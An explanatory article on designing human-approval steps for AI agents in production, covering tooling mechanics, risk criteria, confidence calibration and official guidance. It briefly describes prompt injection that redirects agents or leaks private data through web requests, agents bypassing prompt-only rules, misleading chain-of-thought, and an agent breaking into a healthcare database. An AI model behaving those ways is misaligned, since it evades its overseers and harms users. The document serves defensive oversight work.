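# Which actions of AI agents in production should wait for human approval

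## How an approval step works

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Organisations now run agents on live systems, where the agents edit files, answer customers, update databases and make payments. An approval step holds a proposed action until a person accepts, rejects or edits it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in use as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin, and found approval steps in 15 of them.

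Governments, AI developers and cloud providers all publish advice on which actions should wait for human approval, but their advice differs. Knowing how the approval step works helps in understanding these differences. Two products can both advertise human approval even if one shows the reviewer the exact payment and the other shows little more than a button.

### The agent and its tool calls

A language model on its own produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation with particular values, such as canceling order 123. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and runs the operation. An approval step makes that software wait to run the operation until a person approves it.

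The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and its permissions for those tools. Autonomy is how freely the agent decides what to do towards its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a person is involved. A software agent that may search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot write to files or reach outside systems, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. If the same agent had write access and could use the web, but needed approval at every step, it would have a large action-space and little autonomy.

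Adding an approval step reduces an agent's autonomy but doesn't change its action-space. An agent that needs approval to delete a database still has the means to delete it, and could do so without approval if the step fails.

How much autonomy to grant is the developer's choice. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a developer can take the same capabilities in the same setting and still decide how much the agent does without its user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. IMDA cites that work for its own scale, which has four levels:

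- Agent proposes, human operates: the person reviews and approves every action.
- Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- Agent operates, human approves: the agent works alone and stops for approval only when something fails or a step is critical, for instance a payment over a set limit or the deletion of a database.
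- Agent operates, human observes: the agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

Payments appear at both middle levels, so the difference between them may be a single number in a settings file. An organisation also doesn't have to pick one level for the whole agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool.

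### One cancelled order

*Guardrails and human review*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, gives the example of a customer-support agent with one tool, cancel_order. The developer has set the tool to "needsApproval: true". A user asks the agent to cancel order 123.

The model writes a call to cancel_order with 123 as the order number. Before the call runs, the surrounding software looks up the approval rule for that tool. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for the Python version, the call goes ahead without a prompt if someone has already approved it, and the run pauses if no decision is on record. When the run pauses, the software records an interruption instead of cancelling the order, so the order stays active.

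The application can now save the state of the run and shut down. The saved state includes the application's own context, the decisions so far and the inputs to the tools, which is enough to rebuild the run later, even in a different process. OpenAI warns developers to keep secrets out of that context, because they would be saved with it, and suggests storing a version marker with the state in case the agent's code changes while the request is pending. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers approvals that stay open for months or more without keeping an agent running.

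A person then sees the request. OpenAI's fuller samples display the tool's name and arguments, followed by a yes-or-no question. If the person approves, the cancellation runs as proposed. If the person refuses, the order stays as it was and the software sends the model a rejection message. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript includes an option for developers to write their own message. In either case, the same run resumes where it stopped. If the model responds to a refusal by proposing another call to a tool marked as needing approval, the run pauses again.

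OpenAI's pages describe only approval and rejection. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for a widely used framework for building agents, adds two more options. A reviewer can edit the arguments before the call runs, such as by correcting 123 to 132. LangChain advises small edits, because after a large one the model may change its approach and run the tool several times. A reviewer can also "respond", which returns the reviewer's message in place of the tool's result. This suits a tool designed to ask the user a question, but it is a bad way to refuse a cancellation, because the model receives the message as a successful result.

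The setting is in the code beside the tool, so the model does not control whether the pause happens. A developer could instead write "always ask before cancelling an order" in the agent's instructions, but IMDA advises against relying on this. Its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, recommends enforcing approval at the system level where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

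Instead of requiring approval for every call, a developer can supply a function that decides which calls need it. One of OpenAI's Python examples holds an email for approval if the subject line contains the word "refund", so an email with the subject "Your money back" would be sent without review. LangChain documents another fault. Its software runs the function again when the agent resumes, and if the answer has changed to "no approval needed", the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. Suppose a rule requires approval only outside office hours. If the agent proposes cancelling an order at 7 a.m. and a manager rejects the cancellation at 9:30, the order is cancelled anyway.

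LangChain also warns about sending several answers at once. If one is invalid, the approved tools can run while their requests still appear pending, and a reviewer who answers again runs them twice. This matters for a payment, though hardly for a search.

### What one yes covers

In OpenAI's software, an ordinary approval applies to one tool call, identified by its ID. A developer can also offer "always approve", which lets a reviewer approve every later call to that tool for the rest of the run. A reviewer who chooses it when asked about cancelling order 123 has in effect also approved cancelling any other order during that run. OpenAI notes that these standing approvals persist when the application saves and reloads the run. They are the most common way of remembering approvals that Wang and colleagues found in products, and each one adds to the actions that run without review.

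When an agent operates a computer through the screen, a single approval request in OpenAI's JavaScript version can cover several actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking. The interface has to show all of them so the reviewer knows what is being approved.

*ZeroGate* (2026) proposes the narrow alternative, in which a reviewer's approval is a signed pass for one concrete action. The pass expires soon and works only once. When the action is about to run, a gate checks that the request still matches the pass and that the approval is still valid and unused. The paper tests selected rules on cases that the researchers wrote themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how the design would handle real attacks. But the logic is sound, because a person who approves a cancellation has approved only the details of that cancellation. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) achieves a similar result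 with a simpler design. The system stores the tool's name and parameters when it asks for approval and later runs the action from that stored copy, so the values cannot change between the reviewer's decision and the action.

Not every call should reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying deny rules first to block dangerous actions outright, then allow rules to let low-risk ones through, and sending the rest to a person. This keeps the queue short, which matters because people who answer many prompts pay less attention to each (approval fatigue).

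### What the approver sees

The prompt for order 123 is accurate but little help to a reviewer, because it shows only a tool and an order number. The reviewer would want to know whose order it is, what it is worth, whether it has shipped, what the customer wrote and whether staff can reinstate it.

Products vary widely in how much they show users when asking for approval. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions and Manus by default ask for permission with almost no context, so users are more or less guessing. Claude Code by default shows the raw command, which helps programmers but few other users. Some systems explain the risk, and some show a "diff", a line-by-line view of what would change in a file. Prompts for file edits and whole plans show the most information, while prompts for single commands, which make up most approvals in daily use, show the least.

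Recommendations for what an approval request should contain overlap but differ in detail. Amazon Web Services (AWS), in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, asks for a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history of the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the action, the reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. Cloudflare wants the request to show all the action's arguments. IMDA asks for short, clear requests instead of long logs or raw data, with the risk stated plainly and possibly a confidence score.

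The agent's reasoning is the least trustworthy item on these lists. IMDA itself cautions that a model's written chain of thought may not accurately explain why it acted. A fluent justification for cancelling the wrong order could make a reviewer more likely to approve it. The tool call's arguments determine what will happen, so the approval screen should always show them.

Plain-language summaries raise the same difficulty in a milder form. IMDA describes how CodeBuddy, the coding agent of the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complicated commands to its users. For a dense line of shell code that copies and compresses a database, CodeBuddy tells the user where the backup will go, that a password prompt will follow and that the original data will stay unchanged. For most people this is far better than the code alone, but they are then approving the explanation and have no independent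 way to notice if it is wrong. Showing the command beside the explanation at least gives an expert the chance to spot an error.

### Who may approve

With a coding assistant, the person who set the task usually approves the steps. In a company, the approver may be someone else, and software can enforce that. In *Agent-First Tool API*, each tool's policy lists its approvers. Cloudflare's sample code for sensitive operations waits for a set number of approvals and rejects a second one from the same user.

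The approver also has to be able to judge the action. IMDA gives the example of people who build software by describing it to an agent and may lack the engineering skill to review the code. Dayos, a business-software company described in the same framework, lets its IT agent diagnose a failed connection between systems and write up a proposed fix, but a qualified engineer must sign off before the fix runs. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for both approvals and rejections. AWS calls for a record of who decided, when and why.

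Such a log is worth checking because an action can be marked "approved" without a person having looked at it. OpenAI describes human review as a pause in which "a person or policy" decides, and for some tools a developer can attach code that approves or rejects a call immediately, without pausing the run. The shortest sample on OpenAI's page prints the name of the pending tool and approves it on the next line. This is a placeholder for a real decision, and if a developer copies it into production unchanged, it will approve calls without anyone reviewing them.

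### When nobody answers

Reviewers are sometimes off work or miss notifications. AWS considers an approval process without a timeout a design error, because the agent can stall indefinitely. Cloudflare's expense-claim example allows seven days for approval, and a companion sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request after a day.

There is less agreement on what should happen when the time runs out. The example in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, documentation for a system that runs long processes, cancels the action. Cloudflare escalates or rejects the request. AWS passes it to a second reviewer or falls back to a "safe default", while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* offers a choice of asking again, proceeding with a safe default or aborting. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to "fail closed", so the action does not run if the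 review times out or becomes unavailable. IMDA recommends denying the action when supervisors can't be reached, or when the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

For nearly all actions that need approval, a request that nobody answers should be denied. If unanswered requests were approved, actions would go ahead unreviewed whenever a reviewer was overloaded or the notification server crashed. An attacker who could flood the queue could also get actions approved without any further access. Denying a cancellation, by contrast, usually just delays it and annoys the customer. The exceptions are actions where waiting is dangerous, such as revoking a stolen password. For these, the organisation should decide in advance what the agent may do alone.

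A late approval can also cause problems. Order 123 may have shipped by the time the manager returns from holiday. Resuming with exactly the approved values guarantees that the agent cancels the order the manager saw, but not that cancelling it still makes sense. Putting an expiry date on the approval helps, as does checking the order's status again just before the call runs.

### Plans, and review afterwards

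A person can also approve a plan instead of each step. Devin, a coding agent, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code, according to Wang and colleagues. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before they approve it, which can be more productive than only accepting or rejecting it. Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of the dozens that its steps might require, and the reviewer can catch a misunderstanding before any work begins.

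A plan gives the reviewer less detail than the individual calls would. A plan to "cancel the customer's duplicate orders" may be sensible, but it doesn't show which orders the agent will cancel. The agent may also depart from the plan later, either by mistake or because of prompt injection, where hidden instructions in content it reads redirect it. Approving a plan therefore gives little assurance about any payment or deletion in it, so those calls need their own check when the agent proposes them.

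A person can also review an agent's actions after they happen. At Dayos, the agent handles about 60% of IT tickets, such as password resets and access requests, with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample of its records every two weeks. Dayos accepts this because it can reverse every action in that group. An audit finds mistakes and shows where the agent needs tighter rules, but it can't prevent the mistakes it finds. It can therefore replace prior approval only where someone will notice the damage in time and can repair it.

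### Controls that work alongside approval

Approval is one of several controls. A permission limits what the agent can read, change or spend. Software outside the model enforces it, for instance by opening only the orders of the customer in the conversation. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's actions cannot reach other systems, so a developer could let it cancel copies of orders without affecting the real ones. An action classifier is a second model that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs, without waiting for a person. Rollback restores the state before an action, which for order 123 means reinstating it, if the warehouse and the payment provider still allow that.

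## What makes an action high-stakes

An action is high-stakes if getting it wrong would do enough harm to justify a stronger check than the agent's other actions get. To apply that definition, an organisation has to estimate how much harm an error would do and how likely one is. IMDA calls these impact and likelihood, and lists factors that raise each.

| Factors that raise impact | Factors that raise likelihood |
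|---|---|
| A domain that tolerates little error, or critical processes that depend on the agent | More freedom for the agent to choose its own steps |
| Access to sensitive data, especially if the agent's memory lasts between sessions | A complex task, with many steps or difficult analysis |
| Access to external systems, which the agent could overload or leak data to | Exposure to external systems, which can feed the agent hidden instructions |
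| Power to change data as well as read it, and a wide range of tools | An outside supplier, which limits what the organisation can see and control |
| Changes that are hard to reverse | A complex system, such as several agents that hand work to each other |

The simplest way to combine the probability of an error with its harm is to multiply them. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm of each tool call as p × c, where p is the probability that the call is wrong and c is the harm it would then do. If a web search and a bank transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the transfer has the higher expected harm because an error could lose the whole sum, while a wrong search wastes a few seconds.

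IMDA's factors describe a whole deployment, but approval applies to individual tool calls. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool low, medium or high, according to whether it has write access, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A rating per tool is still coarse, because the same refund tool can return $5 or $5,000.

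### Seven criteria for a single action

Severity is the harm an action does if it is wrong. Paying $50,000 to the wrong supplier is far more severe than giving a meeting the wrong title. If severity alone decides which actions need approval, reviewers will have to check a lot of safe work. A monthly payroll run moves more money than most things a company does, but a reviewer is unlikely to find a mistake if the amounts and accounts match last month's.

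Scope of effect is the number of people, records or systems that one action can change. One missing condition in a database command can turn "delete the expired coupons" into "delete all coupons". For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the permission questions, 81.3% were more willing to approve a request with clear bounds. But the number of records doesn't measure how much each one matters. Changing 10,000 rows in a test copy hurts nobody, while changing the one row that holds the company's payroll account could divert everyone's wages.

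An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort and expense. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. But reversibility alone does not determine whether an action needs approval. A thank-you note to a customer is irreversible and hardly needs approval. Switching off a hospital's booking system is easy to reverse, but patients may be harmed in the ten minutes before someone turns it back on.

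Data is more sensitive the more harm its exposure would cause. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) classifies health, credentials, finances, location and private messages as sensitive. Patient records are clearly sensitive, but nearly every tool call in a clinic involves one, and requiring approval for each would train staff to approve requests automatically. The criterion also misses facts that become dangerous in combination, such as a home address and the dates of a holiday.

 

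One criterion is whether an action affects people other than the user or outside the organisation. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) includes it in a taxonomy of mobile-app actions because an action can change other users' data, privacy or reputation. Posting publicly that the user is travelling is an example. But this criterion alone doesn't determine the stakes, because a calendar invitation to a supplier reaches an outsider and does little harm, while a mistaken disciplinary note stays inside the company and could lead to someone losing their job.

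An action is authorised if the user asked for it or the task requires it. Authorisation differs from permission, since an agent may have access to a bank account that its current task gives it no reason to open. In Yan's experiment, a simulated agent helping with a trip read the user's bank transactions to assist with budgeting, which nobody had requested. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action individually, 12 allowed this. The agent also phoned the airport, unasked, to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 allowed that. A rule based on authorisation alone would therefore block actions that most people don't mind. It would also allow a disastrous action that the user requested, such as deleting an "old" database that a live system still needs.

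The target of an action is uncertain when it is unclear whether the record, file or person named in the call is the one the user meant. For example, an agent may propose closing Maria Lopez's account when the company has two customers with that name. This criterion flags vague searches that are harmless to repeat, and it misses cases where the agent picks the wrong Maria without noticing there are two. In CASEL, ambiguity leads to a clarifying question instead of an approval request, which makes sense because a supervisor may not know which Maria the user meant either.

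### Reversibility depends on the surroundings

When an agent deletes a database table by mistake, the harm depends on whether staff can restore the data, even though the command is the same either way. If they have a recent backup and have practised restoring it, they may be able to fix the mistake in an hour. Without a backup, the data is gone. If the backup is untested, staff won't know how bad the mistake is until they try to restore the data.

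Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the table holds delivery addresses, the last backup ran at midnight, and the agent deletes the table at 2 p.m. The backup lacks the changes made since midnight, so the first condition fails. If only a database administrator can run the restore, the second condition also fails. The third fails if a courier has already left with unlabelled parcels.

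Restoring the old state can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of text files, they erased a colleague's later edits every time. They also closed browser tabs that held unsaved drafts, then reopened them. This recovered text from a plain text box in their Chromium and Firefox setups but not in their Safari setup, and none of the three recovered a draft from a rich-text editor. A rule that labels "close tab" as reversible would therefore be correct only for some combinations of browser and web page.

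An undo command can't reverse effects outside the system it controls. IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An agent that lists a $900 laptop at $90 can correct the price in seconds, but the twelve people who already bought one still expect delivery and may be legally entitled to it.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A mistaken charge, for example, is compensable because a refund gets close enough to the earlier state at a known cost. They suggest that an agent act freely if the action has no effect, act and then notify someone if it is restorable, and ask or draw on a pre-approved budget if it is compensable. The agent should ask every time if the action is hard to recover from, and never act alone if it is irreversible.

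### When reading is high-stakes

Reading sensitive data can be high-stakes even though it leaves the data unchanged. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more comfortable granting read-only access than other permissions. But 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, compared with 23.4% who would never let it delete anything. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts access to sensitive data and lasting changes to data at the same level on its five-point risk scale.

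Once an agent has read something private, the information may persist in its memory or logs. The agent can also leak it while appearing only to read a web page, because the address it requests can contain text from a private file. An attacker could use prompt injection to cause such a leak without the agent sending an email.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks to compare approval rules. In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and they could tie it to a particular action. Requiring approval only for writes would have paused that action in 18 of the 29. Also requiring approval for web requests to unlisted sites after the agent had read data would have paused it in all 29, while raising the number of prompts across 1,209 harmless runs from 1,895 to 1,904. The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the whole gain depends on treating a web visit as a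 possible leak. Still, the increase in prompts is small, and the result suggests judging the stakes of a read by what the agent has already seen and where it can send that information.

### Small actions that add up

If a company requires approval only for refunds above $100, an agent can issue 300 refunds of $40, or $12,000 in total, without approval. The chance of an error also grows with the number of actions. If each of 200 independent actions has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

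A mistake in one action can also carry into later ones. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock in later steps. Each order may look reasonable to a reviewer who sees the false figure beside it.

A running total is the natural remedy, but its usefulness depends on what it counts. Zhang and colleagues simulated a limit on the total expected harm of the actions an agent ran without checks. Once a run reached the limit, further actions went to stronger checks. With the same amount of computing, the share of runs with a serious error rose from 7.02% to 11.82%, because the limit used checks on low-risk actions late in the run. A limit on money refunded or records deleted avoids that particular problem, since it counts what the organisation wants to protect. The total has to carry over between runs, or an agent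 that restarts every hour gets a new allowance each time.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Before Dayos let its agent handle internal IT requests, it scored every type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can someone undo the action? Is it realistic for a person to review each step? The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

- Tier 1, 60% of tickets, covers low-severity and fully reversible work such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or objects, with no engineer involved.
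- Tier 2, 30% of tickets, covers moderate-severity and partly reversible work such as changes to the chart of accounts and failed connections between systems. An engineer must approve each fix.
- Tier 3, 10% of tickets, covers production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions. The agent may not touch these, though Dayos will reconsider some of them as safeguards improve.

The percentages count tickets, so they don't show how much of the risk is in each tier. Scoring by type also treats an intern's password reset the same as the finance director's. Calling a password reset fully reversible overstates how easily it can be undone. If an impostor requested it, the impostor is also the user who confirms it, and can read the victim's mail before anyone resets the password again. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to credentials and access as hard to recover, so under their policy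 the agent must ask every time.

The question about oversight also differs from those about severity and reversibility because it covers whether human approval is a practical option. If nobody can realistically review an action, an organisation might automate it within tight limits or forbid it, and the score alone isn't enough to choose between them.

The same questions produce less tidy answers for three other actions:

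| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Can a person review it? | Plausible tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 for a damaged item | Low | Partial, as the customer may not return the money | Yes at ten a day, hardly at a thousand | 1 or 2 |
| Merge two customer records that look like duplicates | Moderate | Full only if the system keeps both originals | Yes, within a minute | 1 or 2 |
| Lock an employee's account after a suspicious login at 3 a.m. | Moderate | Full, apart from lost working time | Not until morning | 1 or 3 |

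One assessor might automate the refund because it is for $60, while another might worry about the thousand refunds a day and the customers who will learn what to claim. An assessor who trusts the saved originals would automate the merge, but a more cautious one would point out that the records may belong to two people, one of whom could then see the other's orders. Assessors disagree most about the locked account. A security officer would let the agent act at once, because waiting gives an intruder five hours, but security changes fall in the tier the agent may not touch under Dayos's own categories.

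### Whether assessors agree

Studies of agreement often report kappa or alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The results vary widely depending on the question.

People largely agree on what a tool does. In Yan's study, three people independently labelled 120 tools, some deliberately ambiguous, from their names, descriptions and input formats. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 (alpha) for the type of action and 0.89 (kappa) for both the sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reach beyond the user's own environment. A language model matched their consensus on the main type of action for 95.8% of tools and on the other two labels for about 86%.

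Raters agree less about how risky a tool is. Li and colleagues had three AI models rate 6,108 tools on a five-level risk scale. Agreement among the models (alpha) was 0.856 for a collection with standardised descriptions and 0.523 for one with vaguer descriptions. A human researcher rated 150 of the tools without seeing the final labels and matched them for 60.0% of the tools, with a weighted kappa of 0.362. The large differences mostly involved tools with unclear access to personal, financial or health data, which the human rated as riskier.

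There is less evidence on reversibility. *Can You Undo It?* reports that one of its two authors reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the project's draft class for 75 of them (50.7%), were higher for 67 and were lower for six. He mostly approved AI-suggested ratings in batches, so these figures don't measure independent agreement. The reasons for the differences are still informative, and they included whether outside observers count and who can carry out the recovery.

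Agreement was lowest on when to interrupt an agent. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three annotators the same instructions and the same 56 actions from one coding run. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, with none flagged by all three, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.047. A single run can't support a general estimate, but it shows that annotators can disagree widely even when they have the same instructions.

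Several safety benchmarks report much higher agreement among human labels. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators used a safety criterion written for each case and disagreed on only 6 of 216 agent runs. Trained experts who marked harmful tool calls for *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.82. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts agreed on 85.0% of 40 borderline phone-agent outputs, with a kappa of 0.748. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), repeated human ratings matched exactly 91.5% of the time for tool-call risk but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness.

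Benchmark designers can discard ambiguous cases, and *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped three agent actions because more than one label was defensible. Companies don't have that option, because a production agent will propose such actions anyway. Specific questions still seem to help, so an organisation will probably get more consistent tiers by asking who can see the result and who can restore the old state than by asking for a risk score from one to five.

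### The agent's own confidence as a trigger

A developer's question on the DeepLearning.AI forum, *Which AI actions still need human approval in production?*, lists confidence scores as one possible basis for approval rules. Such a rule is appealing because the agent would act alone when its confidence score is high and ask for approval when it is low.

According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent deciding whether to ask for approval needs an accurate sense of how often it is wrong, and it must weigh the cost of an error against the cost of asking. If a reviewer catches every error, review is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of the error. With a review that costs $2, that threshold is 5% for a $40 refund and 0.01% for a $20,000 transfer. The agent should therefore skip review of the transfer only if it knows it is right at least 99.99%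 of the time.

Models' measured confidence is far less accurate than that. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate the chance that finished solutions to 100 coding tasks were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, against a true success rate of 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% against 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Confidence often fell during a run, but by about the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Newer models have replaced these three, so the exact gaps may be out of date. The study also measured success at whole tasks, which isn't the same as the safety of one action.

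*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the scores are still useful for ranking cases, though not as probabilities. Training can improve the ranking, as Hathidara (2026) showed in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* with a small model in text games and a simulated shop. Before training, the model's confidence separated successful from failed runs little better than chance. Afterwards, a step from a successful run scored higher than a step from a failed one in 68% to 85% of pairs, which is still far too unreliable for a $20,000 transfer.

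Even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared rules for choosing which actions get the strongest checks, using the same amount of computing for each rule. When they ranked actions by probability of error alone, 14.75% of runs contained a serious error. Ranking by consequence alone cut this to 4.38%, and ranking by the product of the two gave 5.82% and the lowest average harm. Part of the gain came from sending about twice as many actions to people, and the simulation optimistically assumes that human approval removes 96% of errors.

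Asking the user when a model has low confidence has also had modest results in practice. Yan tested a model that sorts tools into categories so that a user's rules can block them. It missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence answers to the user reduced that only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes, and raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. A system can therefore reasonably add a review when the model's confidence is low, but confidence is a poor reason to skip a review that the action's size or permanence would otherwise require.

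## What governments and security agencies reserve for human approval

Most official advice on agents is voluntary, and most of it tells organisations to require human approval for risky actions without specifying exactly which ones. Singapore's IMDA framework comes closest to a list, naming four triggers for approval with examples of each. Its current version, 1.5, was published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, treats approval as part of cyber security. The Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote it with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Government also sets requirements for its own agencies in an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI.

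In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released two texts on agents in October 2026. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out principles for agents' identities and access rights. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) deals with agents that take serious actions nobody told them to take. "Super intelligence" here means AI. A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

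Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only legislation among these texts, and it doesn't apply yet.

| Text | Does it bind anyone? | Audience | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, agent framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them | Wrong, unauthorised or unfair actions, data breaches, disruption of connected systems |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Attacks on and through agents, and agents that behave unexpectedly |
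| Australian Government, addendum | It states what agencies "must" do but names no penalty | Australian government agencies | Unsafe or unreliable outcomes, and decisions for which nobody is accountable |
| Booth, identity tenets | No | Agencies and businesses that deploy agents, and standards bodies | Impersonation, stolen credentials, excessive access, prompt injection |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | No | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Significant actions that nobody instructed |
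| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |

Singapore's advice may become stricter. In October 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian healthcare database, members of Parliament asked how well the country could withstand such agents. A minister replied that existing guidelines and regulations already apply to agents and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them (The Business Times, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The options for essential services and other high-risk uses include stronger regulatory oversight (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). For now, the framework is guidance that recommends measures (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for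 Agentic AI*, 2026).

### Singapore's four triggers

IMDA advises organisations to define the points at which an agent must wait for a person, and suggests four kinds:

- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in high-risk domains like healthcare or law, and doing anything that may create liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.
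- Atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work scope or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median distance.
- Limits set by the user, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

These examples are too broad for a company to copy word for word. "Sending communications" covers every order confirmation a shop emails to its customers. "Making payments" has no minimum, although IMDA's scale of autonomy includes a level at which only payments above a set amount need approval. IMDA also accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. A company therefore has to set the thresholds itself, which involves most of the difficult decisions.

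The examples also include editing sensitive data but not reading it, although IMDA counts access to sensitive data as a factor that raises the impact of an error. Under the examples alone, a clinic's agent whose job involved patient files could read every one of them without approval. Only the trigger for atypical behaviour would stop a read, and only if the agent opened something outside its usual scope.

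Unlike the other triggers, that one depends on the agent's past behavior. A developer can mark a payment tool as needing approval before the agent runs, but to find unusual actions, software has to compare each action with what the agent normally does. This can catch one bad choice among hundreds of routine ones. For example, choosing a delivery route is neither high-stakes nor irreversible, and no sensible company would have a person approve every route, but a route twice the normal length is worth checking. However, a new agent has no history to compare with, and a mistake the agent has made since its first day will look normal.

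Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, applies most of these triggers. It can read files without approval, but needs approval to edit files, run shell commands or make network requests. Approval to edit a file lasts for that session, while approval for a shell command is permanent for the project or the command. If a developer has allowed a command that fetches a page of documentation, CodeBuddy can prompt for approval again when a later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file. Users can relax the defaults for a documentation site and tighten them for a project with access to production systems.

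Approval for a shell command lasts longer than approval for a file edit, which seems backwards because a shell command can do everything a file edit can and much more. Tencent relies on the check for suspicious commands to compensate, so how safe an old approval is depends on how well that check recognises dangerous variations.

IMDA also tells companies to test before launch whether an agent asks for approval when it should. In October 2026 it released a starter kit for testing agents, which covers whether they stay within their permissions and whether safeguards work, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. A trigger like "permanently deleting data" is easy to test, since a tester can ask the agent to delete something and see whether it stops for approval. Testing the trigger for atypical behaviour takes more work, because the tester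 has to invent behaviour that the monitoring software hasn't seen.

### Decisions that stay with people

IMDA's first trigger covers decisions as well as actions. IMDA gives the example of X0PA, a recruitment software company that reserves some decisions for people. X0PA's agents score and rank applicants and can interview them, but people shortlist applicants and make the final selection. Recruiters see the matching scores and the reasons for the ranking, and they can override the agents' recommendations.

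X0PA also trains recruiters on where the agents go wrong. The agents may misread an unusual career path or produce a less confident evaluation of someone with little structured data. Interview agents may miss context such as a candidate's communication style or atypical experience. This training is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because recruiters learn which applications deserve a second look.

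The shortlisting checkpoint gives more protection the further down the ranking the recruiter reads. If 800 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications before approving the shortlist, the agent has in practice rejected the other 770 people, even though the decision formally belongs to a human. The applicant with the unusual career is probably among them. Having recruiters also read a random sample of low-ranked applications would show how often the agent ranks such applicants low.

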